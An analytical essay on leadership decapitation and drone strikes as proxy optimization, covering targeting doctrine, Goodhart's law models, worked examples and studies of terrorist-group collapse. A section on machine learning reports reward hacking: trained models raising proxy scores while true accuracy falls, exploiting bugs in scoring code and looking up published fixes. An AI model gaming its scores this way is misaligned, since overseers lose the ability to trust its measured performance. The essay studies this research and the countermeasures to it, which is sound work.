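# Decapitation and Drone Strikes as Proxy Optimization: When Targeting Measures Part from Political Aims

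## Targets, measures and political aims

Decapitation is the killing or capture of the leaders of an armed group or state. Governments do it by arrest, commando raid or air strike. In *Leadership Decapitation*, Jenna Jordan describes it as the primary tool of current counterterrorism and says its use has grown substantially since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Killing a leader may cripple his group, and it also has domestic appeal because it shows a frightened public that its government is acting.

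Drone strikes only partly overlap with decapitation. Some have killed known leaders, including Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, who died in a strike in Yemen in June 2015. But most US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, as Jordan notes. Some were "signature strikes", which had no named target. Analysts instead picked out people whose behavior fitted a pattern they associated with militants, such as training at a suspected camp or traveling armed toward a border. Militant deaths in these strikes are harder to count than deaths of named targets, which someone can in principle verify, because the claim that the dead were militants may rest on little more than the pattern that prompted the strike.

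The evidence on these campaigns bears on whether the strikes reduce violence, and whether a force that optimizes for the number of strikes and leaders killed could tell if they did not.

### From nomination to assessment

In US military doctrine a target is an entity or object that performs some function for the adversary. Its importance comes from what engaging it would contribute to the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out a cycle of six phases:

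1. The commander issues objectives, priorities and rules about who may approve what.
2. Staffs study the enemy as a system, pick out the people or facilities it depends on, and nominate them. Targets that survive checks of the intelligence and of the rules go onto a prioritized list, which the commander or a delegate approves.
3. Planners work out which weapons or other means would produce the desired effect.
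4. The commander assigns forces.
5. Units plan and carry out the mission.
6. Analysts assess the result, and the cycle starts again.

Targets that carry a high risk of civilian harm or diplomatic trouble may need approval from the president or the secretary of defense. Planners use deliberate targeting for targets they know about in advance, and dynamic targeting, which is faster, for those that turn up during operations, such as a commander who appears on a road for an hour. The CIA ran the drone campaign in Pakistan under its own, mostly secret procedures, so the military cycle is only a rough guide to how those strikes came about.

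The sixth phase is narrower than its name suggests. Chance Smith's *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* explains that it includes battle damage assessment, in which analysts compare data from before and after a strike to judge the physical damage and the loss of function. They also review how the munitions performed and recommend whether to strike again. Even this limited check has often failed. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO had no permanent damage-assessment staff in its air operations center. Over Kosovo and Serbia in 1999, slow assessment led the coalition to use scarce precision weapons on targets that it did not need to hit again. During the three weeks of major combat in Iraq in 2003, a 25-person cell developed more than 3,000 targets and assigned over 2,000 for attack, but air planners, in a phrase Smith quotes from an earlier history, "had little sense of the progress they were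 making".

### Performance and effectiveness

*Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual that the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) produces for the US services, gives the current doctrinal terms for this difference. A measure of performance is "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed", such as sorties flown against approved targets near a city. A measure of effectiveness is an indicator of change in the state of a system, which staffs track by comparing observations over time. The first shows whether a force is doing things right, and the second shows whether it is doing the right things. Measures of effectiveness could include the number of enemy patrols near that city or of roadside bombs on the main supply route.

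ALSSA states explicitly that good performance does not establish effectiveness, because the force may have chosen the wrong task or done the right task badly, or the adversary may have found a counter. It also acknowledges that the right measures of performance are typically simple to choose, while the right measures of effectiveness are typically hard to choose.

The definition of effectiveness covers change but not its cause. Enemy patrols may become less frequent because air strikes frightened the enemy or because winter came, and the indicator changes by the same amount either way. ALSSA treats cause separately and advises staffs to test several hypotheses and look for evidence against the one they favor. This advice is sound but falls well short of a method. Most of the manual's sample measures also concern what the enemy does. One worked example, from a Marine Corps exercise, tracks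 whether a partner country's government and its key clans support the operation, which is much closer to a political aim.

In Small Wars Journal's *MOE as a Chimera* (2026), US Army colonel Jeremy Mushtare argues that the army treats damage assessment as a specialty with validated methods but leaves the assessment of effectiveness largely to professional judgment. He describes a staff in the Indo-Pacific that had to assess a multinational exercise in 2022. Relying heavily on tools that scraped social media and online news, the staff concluded that the exercise had "limited impact", because a crisis over Taiwan had crowded it out of the online conversation. Intelligence and diplomatic reporting suggested otherwise, but the staff had used the data that was easiest to get. Mushtare writes about peacetime competition, where effects are mostly political, whereas a campaign of strikes also leaves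 physical traces. His criticism still applies to strikes when a staff has to judge whether a war is ending.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an aim that is hard to measure. The number of leaders killed can serve as a proxy for how much a group has weakened, and the group's weakening as a proxy for how much safer a country has become. Proxies are unavoidable in war because nobody can measure lasting security directly.

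Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people using it for control (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The economist Charles Goodhart made it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Suppose that groups that lose many leaders also tend to decline, because police who have penetrated a group both arrest its leaders and foil its plots. If a ministry then rewards the police for each leader they catch, officers have reason to arrest whoever is easiest to find and call that person a leader. Arrests rise, but they become a weaker indicator of the group's decline.

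Over-optimization means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it stop helping the aim or start to harm it. The proxy may have been a good one at first. The first few strikes might kill men whom a group cannot replace, while the hundredth might kill a driver and enrage his village. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures. They regard artificial intelligence as an especially critical case because the danger grows with the power used to optimize the proxy.

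In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) borrow the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, the optimization of time and labor, and efficacy, the ability to achieve a wartime objective. They argue that armed forces have come to pursue efficiency as if it were efficacy, and that results still appear to be measured in body counts and destroyed equipment. Their evidence is mainly a run of wars, from Vietnam to Gaza, in which elaborate targeting did not bring victory. This is good evidence that precise targeting is not enough to win, but weaker evidence that it did no good, since a war can go badly for many other reasons.

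### The chain of outcomes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every operation to form "a logical chain of causes and effects" from tactical engagements to strategic objectives. Five steps are enough to describe that chain for strikes.

| Step | What one could count | What can go wrong before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes made | Sorties, missiles fired | The missile misses, or the intelligence was wrong |
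| Targets hit | Leaders killed, sites destroyed | A deputy takes over, or followers take revenge |
| The group's own attacks | Attacks that the group claims or that analysts attribute to it | Other groups step in, or the violence moves elsewhere |
| Total violence over a wider area and time | Deaths and incidents from all sides, over years | Fighting dies down without a settlement, or under a government that people reject |
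| Political aim | A settlement, a stable government, lasting security | |

The first link is less reliable than the word "precision" suggests. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde note that precision strikes meant to kill senior Iraqi leaders during the Iraq War failed to do so and killed more than 100 civilian bystanders.

Even when a strike kills its target, the remaining links may not hold. Abu Muhammad al-Adnani was the spokesman of the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS), directed its operations outside those two countries and was responsible for recruiting foreign fighters. An air strike killed him in Aleppo, Syria, in August 2016. The strike clearly succeeded on the first two steps. Analysts expected the third to follow, and one, quoted by Jordan, said that ISIS would be "scrambling to find a replacement". Jordan writes that in the following months the group kept gaining recruits, holding territory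 and carrying out attacks. This is evidence against the boldest predictions, but it does not show that the strike achieved nothing, because ISIS might have done more with al-Adnani alive.

At the fourth step, the effect of one ISIS leader's death becomes very hard to detect. In late 2016 the Syrian government and Russia were fighting other rebels for eastern Aleppo, and that battle could raise the number of deaths whatever ISIS did. The political aim of the United States was to destroy ISIS, and in 2017 the group lost Mosul and Raqqa, its main cities in Iraq and Syria. Jordan thinks the killing of ISIS leaders probably did not cause the group's territorial setbacks in Iraq, though an observer who looked only at the loss of the two cities might credit the campaign against those leaders.

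Measuring one step therefore tells a researcher nothing about the next, and the effect can even reverse between steps. A strike may disrupt a cell but also cause backlash, meaning that it provokes new recruitment, support or attacks. It may also cause displacement, in which violence moves to another place, target or group instead of stopping. In a study of one group's attacks in one district, displacement would look like success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognize that a tactical strike can do strategic damage, for instance by killing civilians or feeding enemy propaganda, though they present this mainly as a result of poor intelligence or mistaken identification. Backlash can also follow a strike that kills the correctly identified target.

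The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimate that it may take days, weeks or months to tell whether a strike has had its effect, and longer to tell what its indirect consequences are. Two careful studies of the same strikes can therefore disagree just because one followed events for a month and the other for five years.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obvious way to test a strike is to count attacks before it and after it. This goes wrong because commanders do not choose the time and place of strikes at random. They strike where violence is already rising, or where their intelligence is good, and both are connected with what happens next. The change that an observer sees has two parts:

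observed change = effect of the strike + change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a district has 20 attacks in the month before a strike, and insurgents have begun an offensive that would bring 30 the following month if nobody intervened. The strike prevents five, so 25 take place. A simple before-and-after comparison shows five more attacks, which makes a strike that worked look harmful. This is reverse causation, because the rising violence prompted the strike but the observer concludes that the strike caused the rise.

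The error can just as easily make a strike look more effective than it was. Suppose another district averages 10 attacks a month and then, by bad luck, has 20. A commander orders a strike, and the next month there are 10 again. The strike seems to have halved the violence, but the attacks would have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it will affect the apparent results of any policy that people turn to in unusually bad months.

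Good intelligence also creates confounding, because the conditions that produce it can drive both the strikes and the violence. Where villagers have turned against an armed group, they pass on tips that help the force find more of its leaders. The group is also losing its hold there, so its attacks would probably decline even without the strikes. Confounding can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A group preparing an offensive has to move its commanders around and communicate more, which exposes them, so strikes come just before a surge that they did not cause. A reader therefore cannot correct for confounding by assuming that it usually favors one side.

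Doctrine contains examples of the problem. ALSSA explains baselines by imagining a unit ordered to secure the borders of a country that proxy forces have attacked for two years. The staff measures change against data from those two years. That is reasonable for detecting change, but the attacks are presumably also why the unit is there, so the baseline period was not chosen at random.

According to *Joint Publication 3-60*, an AC-130 gunship killed eight enemy personnel in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Civil affairs and reconstruction teams then provided aid packages, medical help and building work in the area. Intelligence later indicated that Taliban fighters there had orders to split into teams of two to five men. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present these orders, together with the civil work, as validation of the attack. The orders suggest that the fighters feared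 another strike, but they do not show that the fighters attacked less. If they did attack less, the aid could have been the reason.

More data on strikes that commanders chose in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Researchers can adjust for earlier levels of violence, as the better studies do, but not for factors they cannot observe, such as the quality of the intelligence behind a strike, which is usually secret. The most convincing solution is a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides which places or groups are struck, so that those struck and those not struck can be compared almost as in a randomized trial.

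## Formal models of how a measure departs from its aim

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that explain why Goodhart's law holds. In their notation, a regulator cares about a goal G, can observe only a measure M, and selects options whose M is above some threshold. For a targeting staff, G is what a strike would contribute to the political aim, and M is the score the staff uses to pick targets. Several of the mechanisms can operate in one campaign, and each needs a different correction.

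### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure is the simplest. The measure equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

A candidate who scores very high on the measure probably also ranks high on the aim, but noise has probably raised his score too. Suppose that analysts score suspected commanders on intercepted calls and informants' reports. The man at the top of their list is likely to be both important and overrated, so they should expect his death to matter less than his score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

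Extremal failure occurs when a regulator pushes a measure into a range where nobody has observed how it relates to the goal. The relation may change at some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, but G = M + y where M > a

Suppose that a force has been killing about five of a group's leaders a year, and attacks have fallen a little after each death. As the force raises the pace to fifty a year, the group splits into cells that do not wait for orders, and killing a leader no longer reduces attacks. The effect can also fade gradually if the relation between deaths and attacks is a curve. Staff who have fitted a straight line to that relation would not predict this, and at five deaths a year the line and the curve may be too close to tell apart.

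In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Let X be the number of active fighters in a district, which drives both their radio traffic and their attacks:

radio traffic = X + noise

attacks = X + other noise

Traffic predicts attacks well as long as the force only listens. If the force bombs the relay stations, traffic drops to almost nothing, but X stays the same and the fighters send their orders by courier. Even if the analysts estimated the correlation perfectly, they were wrong to act on something that correlated with the attacks but did not cause them.

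Adversarial failure requires another agent with his own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is unrelated to it. Another agent who knows this manipulates or selects for X. Militants can do this easily if they work out that analysts rank people by their phone contacts. For example, a commander can give his phone to a cousin, who then gets the high score.

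The other agent may also be on the regulator's side. The regulator offers him a reward for M, so he adds M to his existing goals and looks for the easiest way to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect", after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

### A noisy score and a costly strike

Even regressional failure, the mildest of the four, can make a campaign counterproductive if strikes have a cost. Suppose that a staff has a list of 1,000 candidates. The true value V of striking each one, in units of progress toward the political aim, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The staff cannot see V. It sees a score,

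S = V + noise

where the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Both quantities follow the normal distribution, and the noise is unrelated to V. Variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the variance of S is 1 + 4 = 5, and V accounts for one-fifth of it. The best estimate of a candidate's true value is therefore

expected V = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)) = 0.2 × S

This is a standard result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it to model the training of AI systems. A candidate who scores 5 is worth 1 on average.

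Suppose every strike also does 0.5 units of harm to the aim, through civilian deaths and the anger that follows them. A strike then helps on average only if 0.2 × S is greater than 0.5, so S must exceed 2.5. The standard deviation of S is the square root of 5, or about 2.24, so this threshold is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 13% of candidates exceed it. If the staff works down the list from the top, the expected totals are as follows.

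| Strikes made | Lowest score struck | Net contribution to the aim |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | +21 |
| 132 | 2.5 | +30 |
| 320 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | −72 |
| 1,000 | the bottom of the list | −500 |

The contribution peaks at 132 strikes, and after 320 the campaign has lost everything it gained. The strike count keeps rising to 1,000, and the number of genuinely important men killed rises with it. A briefing could list those men accurately even while the campaign was doing harm.

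A staff that ignored the noise and took the scores at face value would strike all 412 people who scored above 0.5, which would set the aim back about 32 units compared with doing nothing. If better intelligence cut the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to 1, 24% of candidates would be worth striking and the best attainable total would rise from 30 to about 100.

The figures depend on invented inputs, especially the cost of 0.5. If a strike cost 1 unit, only about 1% of candidates would be worth striking. The example also assumes that all strikes cost the same and that one strike does not change the value of the next. With other numbers, as long as the score is noisy and strikes have a real cost, there is still a point on the list where a force should stop, and it cannot find that point by counting strikes.

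The assumption that noise is unrelated to value deserves particular suspicion. Senior commanders may hide well, so that the score understates them, while careless foot soldiers leave traces everywhere and rank too high. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what such a dependence does. If c is the covariance between value and noise, which is negative when the noise tends to be low for valuable targets, the multiplier on S changes from 0.2 to

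(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(noise) + 2c)

With a mild correlation of −0.25, c is −0.5 and the multiplier drops to 0.125. The threshold rises to S = 4, and only about 2% of candidates are worth striking. At a correlation of −0.5, the multiplier is zero and the score carries no information about value. Below −0.5, a higher score indicates a less valuable target. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that raising the measure also raises the goal, on average, when the goal varies more than the noise. Their result does not apply here because the noise varies more.

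The normal distribution is another convenient assumption, because it makes gross errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100 gets 10 extra points by mistake, perhaps because he drives a taxi that half the network uses. About 83 of 10,000 candidates will then score above 8, and about 81 of those will be mistakes. The average true value of the 83 is below 0.2, so strikes at the top of the list do more harm than good, while candidates who score 4 or 5 are still worth striking.

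Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result for AI training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are fairly common, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score while doing no more good than before. They found no sign of heavy-tailed errors in the scoring models they measured, but they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

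According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong selection stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless, then harmful, as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison. If a few leaders matter far more than everyone else in their group, even a crude target list may be good enough to find them. The case for decapitation rests partly on this belief about the distribution of V, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

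### Metrics that inform and metrics that motivate

Besides guiding choices, military metrics affect careers, budgets and reputations, so people who know what headquarters is counting may change what they do. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore model this in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2015) as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose conduct it cannot fully observe.

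In this model, the principal is the leadership, which wants to win the war, and the agent is the force in the field, which decides where to put its effort. The principal must choose among imperfect metrics, which it uses both to learn how the war is going and to motivate the agent. The model's main point is that these purposes conflict. The metric that is most informative about the war may not be the one that gets the best work out of the agent, so a principal that relies on one metric for both has to give up some information or some motivation.

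A much simpler case than their model shows the conflict. A unit has ten days, and each day it can carry out either a raid or a village patrol. Each raid adds 1 point of progress toward the aim and each patrol adds 2, but headquarters can count only the raids. With no reward for raids, the unit spends five days on each and adds 15 points. Headquarters sees 15 points of progress for five raids, or three per raid, and starts to promote officers on the number of raids. The unit now raids for all ten days. Headquarters infers 30 points of progress, but the true figure has fallen from 15 to 10. Rewarding raids has reduced the unit's progress and made the raid count misleading, though it was informative before promotions depended on it.

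Headquarters could survey villagers about how safe they feel and reward officers for the results, which reflect both kinds of work. But such surveys are slow and noisy, and their results depend on much that a unit cannot control, such as an offensive in the next province. Officers promoted on these results would be rewarded largely for luck, which would give them little reason to work harder. Headquarters could also drop the rewards and use the raid count only for information. That would work if the unit were conscientious, but headquarters may have wanted incentives because it doubted that the unit was.

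In *Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 report from the US defense research organization CNA, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues point out that measures of performance are easier to obtain and to manipulate than measures of effectiveness. They recommend using data that the measured organization did not produce, and collecting it secretly or after the event. This protects the data from manipulation, but a measure cannot motivate people who don't know about it.

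### What machine learning has measured

AI developers can rerun a training process as often as their budgets allow and compare the proxy with a better measure at every step, whereas an army cannot fight the same war twice with different metrics. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scoring system, often a second model called a reward model, is a proxy for what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the trained model raises its rating without doing the task better.

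Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known early experiments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, so that its ratings counted as the truth by definition. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model's answers against the small ones. One of their two methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy rating. A larger n means more pressure. They found that the true rating followed the curve

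true rating = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the model gave originally. The number α represents the early benefit of optimization and β the damage that builds up later. The true rating starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, while the proxy rating keeps climbing. Having fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, the researchers used it to predict what would happen at n = 60,000, and the prediction held. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, went wrong more slowly.

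In the worked example above, candidates with higher scores were always worth more on average, and the losses came entirely from the cost of strikes. In these experiments, however, the true rating fell. Simple regressional error cannot produce such a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers had become unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

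A later result concerns how much pressure a given amount of evidence can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on C comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the amount of pressure (the square of d above), σ the spread of true values and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, the gain in true value cannot exceed

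σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

Once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, more pressure cannot raise the ceiling on what the data can support and may do harm. Because logarithms grow very slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only a little over a third, even if every comparison is relevant (p = 1). The researchers trained reward models on amounts of data across that range, and the best true rating achieved with each model closely fitted the predicted form. The formula assumes normally distributed values and does not apply exactly to war, but it suggests that a force whose capacity to strike grows much faster than its knowledge of what strikes achieve should expect to overshoot.

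Recent experiments have found the same divergence on more realistic tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model on a separate test. Both grades rose at first. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's grade kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge is also an AI model and can be wrong, but a constant bias in it would not explain why the two grades moved in opposite directions.

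In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy between steps 15 and 45 while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and formatting its answers properly. It did a lot of all three, but its rate of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Like a measure of performance, those points rewarded activity that usually accompanies good work.

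The decline is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. The damage depends on whether the errors favor the options that optimization selects. Anyone who argues that counting strikes must end badly has to show that the errors in the count do this.

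Models may also exploit a score in ways they disavow when asked. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems that did this by exploiting bugs in the evaluator's scoring code. Such cheating can make measurements hard to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate of how long a task the model could manage ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the testers treated cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

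Developers have partly reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model could not depend on any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak instead of 21.5, a modest improvement that required no extra information about the truth. Stumborg and colleagues independently recommend that defense analysts similarly randomize the measures they use over time.

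Larger improvements have come from methods that check for cheating directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a penalty for detected hacking cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another, but the penalty requires a way to detect cheating during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a coding model that looked up published fixes for the bugs it was supposed to repair. Its developers responded with corrective training examples, adversarial screening of the tasks and audits throughout training.

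By December 2026, some of the newest systems rarely cheated on at least one demanding test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios several times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. This wide gap suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on how developers build and train a system, and that they can do a lot to reduce it.

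### How far the comparison with an army goes

The comparison is closest when a military staff applies one fixed score many times and learns the true result rarely or late. A strike count is easy to collect and arrives daily, like a grade from an inexpensive judge, while evidence about a settlement or a stable government may take years. The remedies also partly apply, but the most effective ones need some access to the true result, which a wartime headquarters lacks.

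A government that finds it should have stopped at the 132nd strike cannot undo the later ones, whereas a developer who finds that a model peaked at step 240 can go back to the version saved at that step. Strikes also affect one another, unlike answers to separate questions. Killing a leader changes his deputy's position and how much the deputy's death would matter, so each strike may change the V of everyone further down the list.

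An army also consists of many people, whereas training adjusts a single model toward a single number. Officers have ambitions and loyalties, and they compete with one another. Some will inflate a count they know to be meaningless, which makes the problem worse than in a laboratory. Others understand the purpose of the campaign and will refuse a pointless strike even though it would raise their numbers, a safeguard that a score alone does not provide. An army also searches far less thoroughly than a computer, since no staff plans 60,000 versions of a raid and carries out the one with the highest score. A staff that ranks targets by hand may therefore never optimize hard enough to reach the worst failures, although software that generates targets quickly could change that.

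A more serious omission is the enemy. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments do not capture adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave malicious actors out of their analysis. In war, people trying to stay alive cause some of the errors in a score. They can turn a well-calibrated score into a bad one in a few weeks, so curves fitted to data without an adversary probably understate how fast a targeting measure decays. The enemy's adaptation can also help the attacker. Leaders who give up their phones and stop meeting are harder to find, but they also find it harder to command, so a strike campaign may achieve something through fear that a count of the dead would not reflect.

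In the experiments, the researchers define the true rating themselves, but governments at war often disagree internally about what they want, and may want several incompatible things. Larsen, in *Substitute for Victory*, argues that politicians have used performance measurements to show the media and the public that a war was succeeding, and that military commands have used them to fend off political interference. If a government mainly wants to be seen to act, a rising strike count serves that aim quite well, and the divergence is between its real aim and its announced one. To judge whether strikes worked, a researcher has to choose an outcome, and people who supported the campaign for other reasons may reject that choice.

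## Comparisons across many groups and campaigns

The scholarly debate over decapitation has centered on three political scientists who studied different outcomes. Jenna Jordan asked whether groups collapse after losing a leader and concluded that decapitation usually fails and sometimes backfires. Bryan Price asked how long groups survive, Patrick Johnston asked whether governments win their wars, and both concluded that decapitation helps. All three count leaders removed by any means, and much of their data predates the drone campaigns, so their results concern decapitation in general.

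### Collapse rates

Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader to arrest or killing. It counts a removal as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. By that test only 17% succeeded, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports that the rate was 54% for groups with fewer than 25 members and 9% for those with more than 10,000. Nearly a third of groups under ten years old dissolved after losing a leader, but none that had lasted 40 years did. Fewer than 5% of religious groups dissolved, compared with a third of those built on an ideology such as Marxism.

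Many groups collapse whatever governments do, so Jordan also looked at groups that had not lost a leader in this way. She found that 70% of them had collapsed, compared with 53% of the groups that had lost a leader. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) also cites this comparison. Jordan concluded that decapitation may keep alive groups that would otherwise have dissolved.

The figures of 17% and 53% seem to describe the same events. Jordan's data covered 298 removals of leaders from 96 groups. 53% of the groups is 51, and 51 collapses are 17% of the removals. A group can collapse only once, so the success rate per removal could hardly have exceeded 32% (96 out of 298) even if every group had collapsed. Groups that survive also give governments more leaders to remove, which lowers the rate further.

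The comparison with the 70% is also flawed because long-lived groups have more time to lose a leader. Suppose that removing leaders has no effect. A hundred fragile groups dissolve within a year, and only 10 of them lose a leader first. A hundred durable groups last for decades, and 80 of them lose a leader at some point. By the end of the study, half of the durable groups have collapsed, both among those that lost a leader and among those that did not. Of the 90 groups that lost a leader, 50 have collapsed, or 56%. Of the 110 others, 100 have collapsed, or 91%. Decapitation would therefore seem to protect groups even though it had no effect. Jordan's gap of 17 points could have arisen in the same way.

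### Survival analysis

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, avoids this problem. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance that a group still active at the start of a year will end during that year. If 10 of 100 groups end in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 end in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years. The researcher compares groups that have already lost a leader with groups of the same age that have not, and counts a group as decapitated only from the year of its loss. The analysis also includes groups still active when the data end, since they have lasted at least that long.

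Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), applied this method to 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. With a few exceptions, he included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one or more of them fatal. He recorded 204 cases in which a state killed or captured a top leader. His model has the form

hazard of a group at age t = h₀(t) × exp(β × x)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk that all groups share, x stands for a characteristic such as having lost a leader, and β is the weight that the data give it. If x is 1 for groups that have lost a leader and 0 for the rest, exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the number by which the loss multiplies the yearly risk. The model can include several characteristics at once. Price controlled for allies, rivals, size, ideology, type of government and the target state's income per person, which he used as a rough measure of its capacity to fight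 terrorism.

He found hazard ratios between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he assumed that the effect lasted for one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. If a group's ordinary risk of ending is 5% a year, these ratios would raise it to between 18% and 34%. The effect also weakened as groups aged:

hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073 × t)

The ratio is 8.8 in the group's first year, when t is zero, and falls by about half to 4.2 after ten years. Price writes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years, but his formula gives a ratio of 2 at year 20 and does not reach 1 until about year 30. Presumably the margin of error at year 20 is wide enough to include no effect.

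Even the raw rates in Price's data, unlike Jordan's, show more collapse among groups that had lost a leader. Of those groups, 93 of 131 (71%) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 of the 76 others (58%). Price's requirement that a group have carried out at least four attacks may explain much of the difference. Tiny groups that attack once and vanish rarely lose a leader first, so including them raises the collapse rate among groups that were never decapitated.

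Survival analysis does not remove confounding. If police arrest a small group's leader and most of its members in the same month, the analysis will count the group's end as an effect of losing the leader. Price found that in the year a leader resigned, groups were 4.7 times as likely to end as groups with no change of leader. The ratio was 5.8 when the group expelled its leader and 7.2 when a state killed or captured him, but the differences between these ratios were not statistically significant. Price infers that any change of leader weakens a group, so states could get similar results by exploiting internal rifts. But leaders also resign from groups that are already falling apart, so the resignation result may reflect confounding.

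His best answer to this objection comes from leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others (p = 0.07). Because a group's weakness does not make its leader ill, this is the most persuasive evidence in the article that leaders matter. However, it rests on fewer than 20 deaths, and the estimate is lower than those for killing and capture. None of these groups ended in the year its leader died. With so few cases, that could be chance, but it would also be expected if the wider crackdown caused part of the immediate effect attributed to an arrest.

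### Why some groups survive

Price expects decapitation to work because terrorist groups are violent, secretive and held together by beliefs. Their leaders rely on charisma and avoid writing down how the group operates. They also fear rivals, so they often train no successor. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to take over. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but the profits attract new leaders. A US and Colombian operation killed the trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993, but his death did not cripple the cocaine trade.

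In *Article Review 15*, a review of Price's and Johnston's articles, Jordan (2012) objects that this theory applies equally to every terrorist group and so cannot explain why some survive. She points out that al-Qaeda in Iraq developed a bureaucracy despite the security risk of keeping records. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), she argues instead that groups survive through bureaucracy and popular support. A bureaucracy has rules for choosing the next leader, and supporters supply recruits and money. Her 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, adds ideology to these two factors. She argues that religious and separatist ideas often have roots in the local community and do not need a particular leader to explain them.

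For the book, Jordan compiled 1,276 removals of leaders between 1970 and 2016. She found that decapitation had no statistically significant effect on how long groups survived and did not generally reduce their attacks. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were the least likely to decline, and the most active groups became more active. In The Cipher Brief, she writes that the tactic is unlikely to work against ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hamas, al-Shabaab and the Taliban. Governments also target these groups repeatedly, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

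Nine groups account for most of the leader removals in Jordan's data. She leaves these groups out of many of her models, as Megan Stewart acknowledges in Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* (2021). But Stewart objects that groups may become resilient because governments keep attacking them. A group that expects to lose leaders has reason to guard them and plan for their replacement, and other groups can copy its methods.

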